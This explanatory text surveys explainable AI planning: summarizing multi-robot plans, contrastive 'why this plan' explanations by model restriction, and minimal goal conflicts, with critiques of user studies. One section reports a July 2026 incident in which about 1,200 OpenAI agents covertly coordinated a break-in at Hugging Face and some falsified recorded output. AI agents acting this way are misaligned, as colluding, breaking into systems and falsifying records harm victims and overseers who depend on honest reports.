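Answers to users' questions also distinguish what is certain from what is possible. If a user asked what happens after the ground robot clears the rubble, the program would report that the robots rescue the victim and that the drone may scan the stairs. If a user asked when the drone fights the fire, the program would report that the rescue must be complete and that the basement check may be complete.

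Users could easily read too much into "may" and "must". "May" means only that the records do not establish the order, and the basement might have nothing to do with the fire. "Must" reflects what happened in the recorded runs. If the drone always rescued the victim first because the victim was always closer, the answer would still contain "must", even though the drone could fight the fire first.

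### What users saw, and two small studies

Participants saw summaries, called HDS for Hasse diagram summarization, so they did not have to read the diagrams themselves. The summaries had a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of ordering rules in plain language. They showed the three most frequent plans from 100 runs and the share of runs that followed each, with a red border around the most common plan.

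The alternative was a separate flowchart for each robot, placed side by side. For nine robots and seven tasks, the flowcharts had 534 points, compared with eight in a Hasse diagram. But each Hasse diagram covers only one run, and all 100 runs in that setting produced different diagrams, so the three most frequent plans would cover only three of them. Answers to questions can also become unmanageable. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answer to a when-question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

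Twenty people took part in the study of summaries. On average, they answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with HDS and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference, and took about the same time with both. Of the seven ratings, only completeness was significantly higher for HDS, as it was for the charts in 2022.

In the study of answers to questions, which had 21 participants, the new method did significantly better on all three question types (when, why-not and what) and all seven ratings. Some of this advantage came from the study's design. One sample question allowed the reply "Maybe", but the explanations used for comparison never mentioned uncertain conditions, so they gave readers little reason to choose it. In the study of summaries, and possibly in this one, participants also learned how well they had done before giving their ratings, which may have favored the method that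 had helped them answer more questions correctly.

### Cutting a joint plan into pictures

Sometimes a user only needs to know that the robots won't collide. In *A Hyper-Logical View on Multi-Agent Path Planning* (Frenkel and Atzmon, 2026), a joint plan lists each robot's place at every time step. Two robots conflict if they are in the same place at the same time step, or if they swap places between one step and the next. A drawing of the whole plan is hard to check for conflicts, because two lines may cross where the robots passed hours apart.

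Almagor and Lahijanian proposed a remedy in 2020, which *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2022) sets out formally. They split the plan into time segments so that no two robots use the same place within a segment. Each segment is drawn as a picture in which no lines cross, so a person can check it at a glance. An explanation is better when it needs fewer pictures.

Suppose two robots follow these paths:

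| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A | B | X | C | D |
| Robot 2 | E | F | G | X | H |

Robot 1 uses X at time 3, and robot 2 uses it at time 4. To find the fewest segments, a program makes each one as long as it can. The first covers times 1 to 3. The second starts at time 4, when robot 2 enters a place that robot 1 has already used, and lasts until the end, so two pictures are enough.

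If robot 2 went around X through two other places, Y and Z, the paths would never cross and one picture would be enough. But robot 2 would arrive one step later. So a team may have to take longer routes to make its plan easier to check.

Finding such a plan can also take much more computation. Dividing a finished plan into segments is quick, but *MAPS-X* (2020) points out that the result may need more pictures than the user is willing to look at, because the planner didn't consider how many it would need. The alternative is to search for a plan with a limited number of segments. Almagor and Lahijanian proved that this problem is NP-complete even for two robots, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Without the limit on segments, such methods exist for any fixed number of robots.

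The pictures show that two robots are never in the same place at once, but they don't prove everything a cautious user might want. Because one segment ends before the next begins, two robots could swap places exactly at the cut without their lines crossing in either picture. A program would have to check those moments separately. The pictures also don't explain why the robots took these routes or which routes depend on each other.

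### From 19 agents to 1,200

The largest team in these tests had 19 robots. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to a summary reprinted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were language models, so much of what they did was in writing.

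People had to work out what this group had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title.

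The investigators picked out key events and a few influential agents, searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people, and sorted the reasons agents gave for joining in. They also made interactive figures of the group's activity. Their account combines selected scenes, as in HIGHLIGHTS, with an outline of who worked with whom, as in the team charts. But the chart methods need a list of tasks, and of the agents each task requires, in advance. The agents in this study had set up their own joint projects, so the investigators had to discover what the tasks were.

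Agents had deliberately falsified some of the recorded output in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators saw were easy to notice. An agent's written reasoning may also not reflect why it acted, so a count of stated reasons is weaker evidence than a count of actions.

Nearly all the material came from one week, July 7 to 13. The agreement with OpenAI excluded other questions, including how well the company's safeguards worked. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the account about what these agents did that week, but much less about what a similar group would do under different safeguards.

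## Answering "why this plan and not that one?"

Before approving tomorrow's delivery route, the dispatcher may want to question it. Fox and colleagues list six questions that he, or someone carrying out the plan, might ask:

| Question | What an answer needs |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | the later action that this one makes possible, or a comparison if the user had an alternative in mind |
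| Why didn't you do something else? | a flaw in the alternative, or evidence that it is no better |
| Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? | a comparison on the measure the user names |
| Why can't you do that? | the missing condition, or a reason why the goals would be out of reach afterwards |
| Why do I need to replan now? | the fact that the plan relied on and that no longer holds |
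| Why don't I need to replan now? | a reason why the surprise leaves the plan valid |

The dispatcher knows the streets, the trucks and the deadlines, so he mostly needs a comparison between the plan and his own idea. Even "Why this plan?" has a foil, which Chakraborti and colleagues take to be every other possible plan.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, tested whether people who know a task ask such questions. They described three tasks in detail to 15 people, then showed them animated plans. The tasks were a family crossing a river, six packages traveling by truck and plane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Participants wrote 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions. Six of those were unrelated to the plan, and the researchers classed the other 151 (90% of all the questions) as contrastive questions about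 the planner's choices.

People seem to ask why-questions once they know the facts. In the household-robot study by Wachowiak and colleagues, where participants knew much less about what the robot was doing, fewer than 10% of the questions were why-questions. Krarup and colleagues also cite a StarCraft study in which over 70% of questions were "what" questions, mostly aimed at uncovering hidden information.

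The 90% figure depends on a broad definition of "contrastive", though. In 75 of the questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan, and the researchers treated leaving it out as the foil. Almost any why-question is contrastive by that rule. Only 35 questions named an action that the participant expected instead.

### From a question to a new plan

Fox and colleagues proposed following the plan up to the disputed step, inserting the action the user suggested, and planning again from there. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, built a prototype that adds this kind of explanation to the user's existing planner. They argue that people who authorize risky plans, for example in oil drilling, need explanations from a planner and a task description they trust.

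Krarup and colleagues developed this into a general method, explanation by model restriction:

1. The user picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the actions or times.
2. The program turns the question into a constraint, such as "truck 2 must drive south".
3. It adds the constraint to the planning task.
4. The original planner solves the new task.
5. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid for the original task.
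6. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs and with colors for added, removed and rescheduled actions.
7. The user accepts a plan or asks another question, starting from any version of the task so far.

The menu has seven types of question, based on what the 15 participants asked:

| Why does the plan ... | New constraint | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| include action A? | leave A out | 75 |
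| use A at this point and not B? | use B at this point | 35 |
| not include A? | include A | 17 |
| put A before B? | put A after B | 10 |
| use A outside a certain period? | allow A only in that period | 6 |
| use A at this time? | use A at least so much earlier or later | 6 |
| not use A in a certain period? | use A in that period, and at other times if needed | 2 |

The researchers write Π × φ for the planning task Π with the constraint φ added. Any plan for Π × φ must be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. Most planners have no command for "include action A", so the program has to express the constraint through facts, effects and goals. For a task ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩ and a required action a, it invents a fact called done and makes three changes:

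- F′ = F ∪ {done}
- add′(a) = add(a) ∪ {done}
- G′ = G ∪ {done}

The goal fact `done` is false at the start and only the action `a` can make it true, so every valid plan for the new task contains `a`. No action has `done` as a precondition, so the rest of the task stays the same. An optimal plan for the new task is therefore the best plan for the original task that includes `a`. To forbid an action, the program adds a fact that is true at the start, must be true at the end, and becomes false if the action is used.

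### Three answers about a second truck

A depot has one parcel for a village to the north and one for a village to the south. Loading or unloading a parcel costs 1. Truck 1 can carry both parcels, and each leg of its trip costs 4. The planner sends it north and then south, which costs 4 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 12. Truck 2 is a small van that serves only the south. Its trip would cost 3, plus 4 to call in its driver. The dispatcher asks, "Why not use the second truck?" and the program requires the plan to include the action "drive truck 2 to the southern village".

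In the new plan, truck 1 delivers the northern parcel for 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and truck 2 delivers the southern one for 4 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 9. The total is 15, so the original plan is still better. Using truck 2 adds 7 for the driver and the trip, and saves only one leg of 4.

Now suppose the second driver is already at the depot and doesn't have to be called in. The new plan then costs 11. The planner missed a better plan, perhaps because it stopped at the first valid one, and the dispatcher was right to object. This happened when Krarup and colleagues put 840 randomly generated questions about 12 standard test problems to a planner. Many of the questions about harder problems led to better plans. In a problem about moving and stacking crates, one random change cut the plan's duration from about 256 to 171.

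The same weakness makes the first answer less certain. A cost of 15 shows that truck 2 is a bad idea only if the planner found the lowest-cost plan that uses it. For tasks with durations and numeric quantities, planners usually can't guarantee that, which leaves the dispatcher with good evidence for the original plan but no proof.

Finally, suppose nobody is available to drive truck 2. No valid plan can include its trip, so the program has no second plan to show, and the dispatcher needs to know why his idea is impossible.

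### When no plan turns up

A planner that returns no plan may simply have run out of time. In the test with 840 questions, the researchers replaced any question that provably had no solution. The planner still found no plan for 86 of the remaining tasks within its time limit (three minutes for most problems), and nobody knows whether those 86 had solutions.

Even a proof of impossibility may not explain much. Fox and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short, clear argument. Krarup and colleagues leave the problem to future work but mention two approaches. One is to find a change that would make the task solvable, such as having a second driver on duty. The other is to simplify the task until a plan exists, then find a necessary step that becomes impossible when the details are restored. If the user's constraint rules out meeting all the goals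 together, the explanation has to identify the goals that conflict.

Proving impossibility is even harder in hybrid systems, where some quantities change continuously. If truck 2 is electric, its battery charge falls throughout the trip, and whether it can go south depends on when it leaves and what it did before. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), adapts model restriction to such tasks and covers eight classes of question. Users can ask about replacing, forbidding or reordering actions, and also whether an action needs to occur so often or whether a plan could take less time or fewer steps.

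No procedure can settle every planning problem of this kind, so Sarwar uses bounded reachability analysis, which examines the situations the system could reach within a set limit. If none of them meets the goals, no plan exists within that limit. Because computers can't calculate continuous change exactly, the analysis allows a small error, set at 0.01 in the thesis. If truck 2 needs 40% of its charge for the trip and has 35%, an error of that size doesn't change the result, so the program can safely report that the truck won't get there.

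Sarwar compared the new plans with the originals and timed the program's answers to seven types of question about a car and a generator, using two planners. These tests show whether the program can produce answers and how quickly, but not whether users understand them. He also developed ways to explain why a task is impossible, including one that divides the task at points every route to the goal must pass through.

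### When the comparison misses the point

A comparison of plans can be a poor answer because the constraint doesn't capture the user's question, the new plan isn't the one the user had in mind, or the difference in cost isn't a reason the user would accept.

*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* gives an example in which the constraint doesn't capture what the user meant. Two trucks each carry one package, and the user wants to keep one truck in reserve. She selects the step that loads package 1 onto truck 2 and asks for package 1 to go onto truck 1 instead. The planner makes that change but moves package 2 onto truck 2, so both trucks still leave. She wanted both packages on truck 1, but the constraint didn't include package 2.

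Planning onward from the moment of her suggestion produces a plan with one truck, but leaves the first part of the plan fixed. If one of the two drivers starts far away, he still walks for 60 time units to reach the trucks, although the other driver could make both deliveries alone. The program can avoid this by replanning both before and after her action, but the new plan may no longer include the circumstances in which her suggestion made sense.

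Krarup and colleagues' answer is to let the user ask again. After seeing the swap, she could forbid loading either package onto truck 2, which leaves only plans with one truck. Two questions in a row have the same effect as one complicated question that she might not have thought of at the start:

Π × φₓ = (Π × φ₁) × φ₂

A series of questions can also deal with complaints that don't correspond to any single constraint, such as "Why does this pallet take so long?" The user can keep tightening the time limits until the plan becomes acceptable or the planner fails. Krarup and colleagues note that a user can reach any valid plan through some series of questions, but this is trivially true because she could replace every action one by one, which amounts to writing the plan herself.

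A constraint can also match the question and still produce a plan that nobody had in mind. In one of Cashmore and colleagues' examples, a warehouse robot, Tom, leaves a shelf without picking up the pallet there, and a user asks why. In the new plan, Tom picks up the pallet, puts it straight back down and then continues much as in the original plan. The new plan takes 23.504 time units, compared with 20.003 for the original, but this difference doesn't show whether Tom should deliver the pallet.

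The same thing could have happened at the depot if the program had required "load the southern parcel onto truck 2". The planner could load the parcel, unload it again and send everything with truck 1, for a cost of 12 + 2 = 14, which is less than the 15 for the real alternative. If truck 2 had no driver, this plan would still be valid, and the dispatcher would not find out that his idea was impossible.

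One remedy is to require that the user's action contribute to a goal. In 2019, Cashmore and colleagues suspected that nobody could build this requirement into the task description. Krarup and colleagues took a step toward it by marking every fact that the suggested action helps bring about and requiring that at least one goal be reached through marked facts. They tried this on the question "Why doesn't Tom set up shelf 4?" Without the extra requirement, Tom sets up the shelf and nobody uses it. When the requirement is added, he puts a pallet on the shelf, picks it up again and takes it to its destination, in a plan that takes 29.003 time units. The action now contributes to a goal, but only because the planner added a pointless stop. A user who notices such a detour can rule it out with more questions.

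The difference in cost may also not reflect what the user cares about. The dispatcher might gladly accept a plan that costs 15 to have both parcels arrive early, or keep the plan that costs 12 when one for 11 exists, because it leaves truck 2 free for emergencies. The cost figures include neither preference. Fox and colleagues point out that for complex tasks, several planners can minimize duration but almost none can minimize anything else. They suggest scoring both finished plans on the measure the user cares about.

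Krarup and colleagues reply that users don't have to state their preferences in advance, since they can add constraints until the plan suits them. This is a good way to get a better plan, but it doesn't explain the original one. "15 against 12" doesn't show that calling in the second driver costs more than it saves. A user can work that out by comparing two plans of six or seven steps, but probably not two plans of 200. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations don't yet use the causal links between actions, and that their participants wanted more than highlighted differences.

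### What the user study measured

Those participants were 20 volunteers aged 23 to 43, most of them students, engineers, programmers or academics. They imagined working in a warehouse where two robots move two pallets between six shelves. They used the system until they were satisfied with their understanding or no longer found it useful. Ten used the full system. The other ten could ask the same questions and saw each new plan next to the original, but without the colors or highlighted costs.

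| | Full system | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Median satisfaction rating, from 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |

The difference in ratings was significant, although the reported p-value of about 0.0000001 is too small for a test with one score per person. The researchers probably treated every rating as if it came from a different participant. Participants commented that the comparisons were useful but that they wanted more reasons. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", and another would have liked a sentence.

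Both groups could ask questions and see new plans, so the study shows that people like highlighting, but not that model restriction explains plans better than another method or no explanation. All the ratings were self-reports. The original plan was also the best possible, so participants couldn't catch the planner in a mistake. The study therefore didn't test the case where the method seems most valuable, in which the dispatcher asks about truck 2 and finds a plan that costs 11.

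### Comparing outcomes for a learned policy

An agent with a learned policy has no plan to compare with an alternative. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, instead compare what would probably happen under the agent's policy with what would happen if it followed the user's suggestion.

They first build a policy from the user's question by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user prefers:

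Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t contains the agent's learned values, Q_I the bonus, and Q_f the values for the alternative policy. The rewards that produce the bonus are scaled by e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state, so they fall to 37% of their full size at distance σ and nearly to zero at 3σ. The agent therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its usual behavior.

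In the mail room, the delivery robot's Q-values are 12 for the lobby and 9.5 for the corridor, so a bonus of 3 would raise the corridor to 12.5 and make the robot choose it. The program would then simulate both policies, translate the results into outcomes that people understand, such as "turns back at a closed corridor", and report the differences. The short form of the explanation includes only outcomes unique to the robot's own policy. Turning back happens only under the user's alternative, so it appears only in the longer form, which lists differences in both directions.

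Explanations can also mislead when the program keeps them simple by following only the most probable course of events. Suppose the corridor is open on 60% of mornings. Its Q-value is then 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 4 = 10.6, so the lobby is still the better choice. But in the most probable case the corridor is open, so the explanation would compare a five-minute trip through the corridor with an eight-minute trip through the lobby, and the robot's choice would look like a mistake. The researchers mention that the program could instead cover all the possible courses with their probabilities, which would avoid this error but make the explanation longer.

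The researchers showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations for an agent crossing a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, and asked which explanation in each pair better helped them understand the agent's behavior. People tended to prefer detailed explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action. The researchers caution that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. They did not test whether the explanations made people better at predicting the agent's behavior.

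## Explaining which goals conflict

Comparing plans can't help the dispatcher if his idea is impossible. Often each of the user's goals is possible by itself and only the combination is impossible. A truck may have enough fuel for any two of three deliveries, and a Mars rover may have enough energy to photograph an ice field or to collect a rock sample on the other side of the map, but not both.

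Oversubscription planning deals with tasks that have more goals than the available time, fuel or money allows. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) describes such a task as an ordinary planning task with a budget that limits the plan's total cost. Every plan must meet the hard goals, and the user would also like it to meet the soft goals. Usually each soft goal has a fixed value, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total value.

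This requires users to put numbers on their preferences before they have seen any plans. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) considers that unrealistic in many cases. People who plan space missions, for example, rely on years of experience that is hard to express as numbers. Preferences can also change. A scientist who insists on one X-ray image may give it up once she learns that it rules out several other measurements.

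Eifler and her colleagues therefore let the user work toward a plan in rounds, an approach that Smith proposed in 2012:

1. The user selects the goals that the next plan must meet.
2. The planner looks for a plan that meets them.
3. The user asks why the plan leaves out some other goal or, if there is no plan, why there is none.
4. The user changes the selection and starts the next round.

A goal here can be any property of a plan that the user cares about, including an order of events ("shopping before sports") or something to avoid ("grandma and the friend are never in the car together"). The program turns each property into an extra goal fact, much as Krarup and colleagues do for an action the user requires.

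### Minimal conflicts and minimal corrections

The explanations in step 3 use two kinds of sets. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines both for a set G of goals that the user is considering. A minimal conflict is a set C ⊆ G of goals that no plan can achieve together, although for any smaller part of C, some plan can. A minimal correction is a set R ⊆ G whose removal makes the remaining goals, G \ R, achievable together, although removing only part of R is not enough.

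Their example is a family afternoon with three goals: shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. Cooking and the match both fall in the evening, and the parent can't do both. Suppose shopping is worth 1 to the family, cooking 2 and the match 3:

| Goals | Possible together? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| shopping, cooking, match | no | |
| cooking, match | no | |
| shopping, cooking | yes | 3 |
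| shopping, match | yes | 4 |

The only minimal conflict is {cooking, match}. The set of all three goals is also impossible, but it is not minimal because it stays impossible without shopping. The two minimal corrections are {cooking} and {match}. The best choice is to give up cooking and keep shopping and the match, for a value of 4.

The conflict and the corrections don't depend on these values. If a birthday dinner made cooking worth 5, the sets would stay the same, but the family would do better to skip the match. So the program can explain which choices are open before the user settles on any values.

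Every impossible set of goals contains a minimal conflict, which can be found by removing goals one at a time as long as the remaining goals are still impossible together. A set is therefore achievable exactly when it contains no minimal conflict, so the user must give up at least one goal from every minimal conflict to make the rest achievable. A set that shares at least one goal with every conflict is called a hitting set, and the minimal corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

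With one conflict this is obvious, but it becomes useful when there are several. Eifler gives an example with four goals, A, B, C and D, and the minimal conflicts {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}. Giving up A resolves the first two but leaves the third, so A alone is not a correction. There are four ways to resolve all three:

| Give up | Keep |
|---|---|
| A and B | C and D |
| A and C | B and D |
| A and D | B and C |
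| B and C | A and D |

Researchers also express a conflict as a dependency between plan properties. In the family's case, every plan that includes cooking excludes the match. Such a statement holds for every plan within the budget, whereas Krarup and colleagues use a comparison with a single new plan.

### Answering "why not?", "what if?" and "how?"

Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent wants to know about cooking. Fouilhé and colleagues use the same sets to answer several questions, which they collected in interviews at a manufacturing company:

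| Question | Sets used | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is cooking not in the plan? | conflicts | It conflicts with the match. |
| What if I insist on cooking? | conflicts | You could no longer go to the match. |
| Can I cook as well? | conflicts | No. |
| How can I find time to cook? | corrections | You would have to give up the match. |

Let T be the goals that the current plan meets and q the goals in the question. For "why not?", "what if?" and "can I?", the program computes

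{C \ q : C is a minimal conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ q}.

It takes the conflicts that consist only of goals already in the plan and goals in the question, then removes the goals in the question. Here T is {shopping, match} and q is {cooking}, so {cooking, match} becomes {match}. For "how?", it computes

{R ∩ T : R is a minimal correction and R shares no goal with q}.

Someone who wants to cook can't use the correction {cooking}, so the answer is the other correction, {match}. In both cases, the program drops any set that contains a smaller set from the same list.

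If the first list is empty, the user can add the goal without a conflict. This happens because the planner guarantees only the goals that the user selected and may leave out others that are compatible with them. If the plan consists only of shopping and the user asks how to add both cooking and the match, the second list is empty because every correction gives up one of the two. The answer is then that adding both is impossible.

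In the example with four goals, suppose the plan meets B and C and the user asks about A. The answer to "why not?" lists two sets, {B} and {C}, because A conflicts with each of them. A user could easily misread this as a choice between giving up B and giving up C. The answer to "how?" is the single set {B, C}, which shows that the user must give up both to achieve A.

### Finding every conflict

A program can find the conflicts by testing sets of goals, starting with single goals and adding more until a set becomes impossible to achieve. It can then skip any larger set that contains the impossible one, because that set is impossible too. Alternatively, it can start with all the goals and remove some until the rest can be achieved together. It can then skip any smaller set of those remaining goals, because that set is achievable too. The first method is quick if a few goals already conflict,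 and the second is quick if nearly all the goals can be achieved together.

Each test is a planning problem, and a program can prove that a set is impossible only by ruling out every plan within the budget. Eifler describes two ways to avoid repeating this work. In the first, the program computes once all the situations reachable within the budget and stores them in a compact form, so it can quickly check whether any of them meets a given set of goals. In the second, it explores the situations once and records the largest sets of goals it manages to meet, abandoning a line of search when it can't lead to anything new. The goals missing from each of these sets form a minimal correction. The conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the corrections, and vice versa.

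The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. If a truck has enough fuel to deliver any 9 of 20 parcels but never 10, every set of 10 parcels is a minimal conflict, and there are 184,756 such sets. Every set of 11 parcels is a minimal correction, and there are 167,960 of those. Most real tasks have fewer because some goals don't affect each other, but the lists can still be too long to read. In one example from Fouilhé and colleagues, an afternoon with 19 goals had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections.

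For this reason, programs in the user studies computed the sets beforehand. If a task is too large, a program can stop early, but it then treats any combinations of goals it has not reached as impossible. As Eifler notes, it might tell a user to give up a goal that the plan could have included.

### A study with and without explanations

Eifler and colleagues tested whether conflict explanations help people choose better combinations of goals. They recruited participants through Prolific for three tasks. In Transport, trucks with limited fuel deliver packages. In Parent's Afternoon, the limits are opening times and space in the car. In Rovers, a Mars rover has limited energy and can send data only at certain times.

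The participants had no preferences about Mars rocks, so the researchers gave each goal a fixed number of points and asked participants to score as high as they could. Participants earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that rose with their score. The planner and the explanations did not use the points. One group could ask why a plan left out a goal or why a selection of goals was impossible, while the other group worked in the same way but could not ask questions. Both groups had up to 30 minutes.

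The paper reports 100 people for each task, 50 in each group. The average score was higher with explanations in all three tasks, but the difference was not always significant. The table gives p-values for the difference in averages, where a small value means that chance alone would rarely produce a gap of that size:

| Task | Minimal conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
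|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transport | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In Parent's Afternoon, people with explanations did significantly better throughout. In Transport, they did significantly better from 15 minutes on, after people without explanations had begun to improve more slowly. In Rovers, people with explanations did better at first, but the others almost caught up.

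Explanations made no significant difference in Rovers, although it has the most conflicts and so might be expected to show the most benefit. The researchers suggest that people needed practice with the software. About half of the Rovers participants had taken part before, and among people with explanations, the returning participants did better than the new ones. But among returning participants, the difference between those with and without explanations was still not significant. Returning participants may also have done better because people who come back are better at such tasks or like them more.

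A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded participants differently in the two groups. They removed people who had not worked meaningfully on the task, but in the explanation group they also removed everyone who had asked no questions. According to Eifler's thesis, they removed 31 of 139 new participants from that group and 5 of 92 from the other. The thesis also lists 70 people with explanations in Parent's Afternoon, while the earlier paper lists 50.

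Removing people who asked no questions could give one group an advantage even if the explanations had no effect. Suppose that a quarter of each group make little effort and earn 50% of the possible points, while the rest earn 80%. If the filter removes the low-effort people from only one group, that group averages 80% and the other about 73%. A fairer comparison would keep everyone in their assigned group. In Transport, the two groups scored about the same for the first several minutes, which suggests that the filter does not explain the whole difference. However, people who make little effort may also give up early, which would produce the same pattern.

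The researchers take the higher scores as a sign that people understood the task better. People who got explanations rated their helpfulness at about 6 out of 7. But Eifler found no significant difference in any task between how confident the two groups were that they knew which goals were possible together. Someone can also score well by following the program's lists without understanding the reasons behind them.

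### Leaving out the plans and drawing the conflicts

In 2026, Schmalz, Groß and colleagues returned to these three tasks, with a slightly different version of Transport, in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations*. MUGS are minimal unsolvable goal subsets, another name for minimal conflicts. The group, which includes researchers from Saarland University and TU Dresden, wanted to know whether users still need sample plans once they have the conflicts, and whether a chart is easier to use than a list.

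Computing a plan took 25 seconds on average and up to five minutes. If the program already has the conflicts, it can determine in a few seconds whether a selection is achievable by checking that the selection contains no minimal conflict. (The formula printed in the paper instead requires the selection to lie inside a conflict, which would rule out shopping and the match for the family.) However, a plan sometimes also meets goals that the user did not select, and without a plan the user doesn't learn that these could be added without changing it.

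The chart shows how many conflicts involve each goal and each pair of goals. In the four-goal example, it would show A, B and C in two conflicts each and D in one.

The researchers compared three versions of the software, with 30 people for each: the original with plans and lists, one with the chart in place of the lists, and one without plans. Every participant did all three tasks, with up to 20 minutes for each. The chart made no significant difference to scores, although people who had it rated the answers about missing goals higher. The only significant difference in scores was that people using the version with plans did better than those using the one without. This difference is reported for Transport in one part of the paper and for Parent's Afternoon in another.

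Schmalz and colleagues conclude that example plans offer no advantage when users are told which goals conflict, but this is a stronger claim than their results support. A study with 30 people per version can easily miss a moderate benefit, and the one difference they found favored the plans. That difference could be due to chance, since they compared scores at every minute, for three tasks and two pairs of versions. All the participants had explanations, so the study neither confirms nor weakens the 2022 result.

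### Asking in ordinary language

The early software gave answers as plain lists, and users could ask about only one missing goal at a time. Eifler and Fouilhé described a newer version in *IPEXCO* (2025). It runs in a web browser and lets users define new goals during planning. Users can choose questions from a fixed menu and get answers from templates, or they can write to a language model. The platform also records what users do and when, so that researchers can use it for studies.

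The language model works out what kind of question the user has asked and which goals it concerns. An ordinary program then computes the sets, and the model turns the result into a reply. In one sample conversation, a user asks for the conflicts and gets three, with five, four and two goals. She asks whether any goal appears in all of them. The model finds one, taking grandma's groceries to her house, and confirms that dropping it would make the task solvable. This is correct because a goal that belongs to every conflict is a correction by itself. With only the lists, the user would have had to notice the shared goal herself.

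Fouilhé and colleagues tested the two interfaces with 131 people, 65 with templates and 66 with the language model. The task was the afternoon with 19 goals and 224 conflicts, worth at most 27 points. It is harder than it looks because the best selection leaves out one of the most valuable goals, a drink with friends worth 3 points. The drink lasts from three to five in the city center, so it overlaps with the parent's own sports and leaves the parent, who is the only driver, no time to get the children to their music lessons across town at five.

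| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average points | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached 27 points | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in points was not significant. People with the language model asked half as many questions, but a question such as "Can I add any other goals?" stands for one formal query per goal. Their questions came to about 42 queries per person, which gave them considerably more information than the template group. Their choices were still only about as good, but the language model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and for making the task easier.

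The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the other cases, it asked for unnecessary clarification or tried to answer without consulting the program that computes the conflicts. They did not measure whether the model's replies were accurate. The model often has to pick out or summarize a few of many conflicts, and leaving one out could lead the user to choose another impossible combination of goals.

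Among people given the language model, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.328). The template group showed no significant correlation. Fouilhé and colleagues think this suggests that the language model helps people who use it actively. That may be true, but the researchers assigned people an interface without setting how many questions they asked. People who are more motivated or spend longer on the task may both ask more questions and try more combinations, and would then score higher even if the answers were useless. Dividing the number of questions by the number of rounds deals with part of this problem and reduces the correlation to 0.254. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores (0.328² ≈ 0.11). Researchers could test whether the questions help by randomly limiting how many each person may ask.

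The researchers did not include a group without explanations because the 2022 study had already found explanations useful. But that study used an easier afternoon with 25 conflicts, and its explanation group excluded people who had asked nothing. The scores of 20.5 and 20.8 therefore show that the two interfaces worked about equally well for this task, but not how people would have done with neither.

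### When the user asks why two goals conflict

Suppose the parent selects cooking and the match and asks why there is no plan. The program returns the minimal conflict, which is that she can't both cook and go to the match. This only restates her question, because it identifies the goals that conflict but not the reason, which could be the time, the car or the distance. She needs the reason to resolve the conflict, for example by moving dinner or asking a neighbor to drive.

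A language model given only the names of the goals and the list of conflicts could hide this gap by guessing why the goals conflict. For example, its explanation may be that there is too little time for two deliveries when the real problem is fuel.

In 2022, Eifler and colleagues left the question of why goals conflict for future work, and Eifler proposes an answer in her thesis. The program loosens the limits of the task, for example by adding energy or extending a time window, and looks for the smallest changes that resolve the conflict. In her example, a rover with 8 units of energy can't both photograph the ice and collect the rock sample. The explanation is that it could do both with one more unit. The mission team can then decide whether to let the rover recharge for longer or give up one of the goals.

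Even with 9 units, the rover can do both only if the team gives up the X-ray images, the photograph of the craters and a soil sample from the ice. The conflict between two goals has become several conflicts that each involve more goals, so the program has to compute the sets again for each change. It can skip some of this work because any combination that was achievable before remains achievable with more energy.

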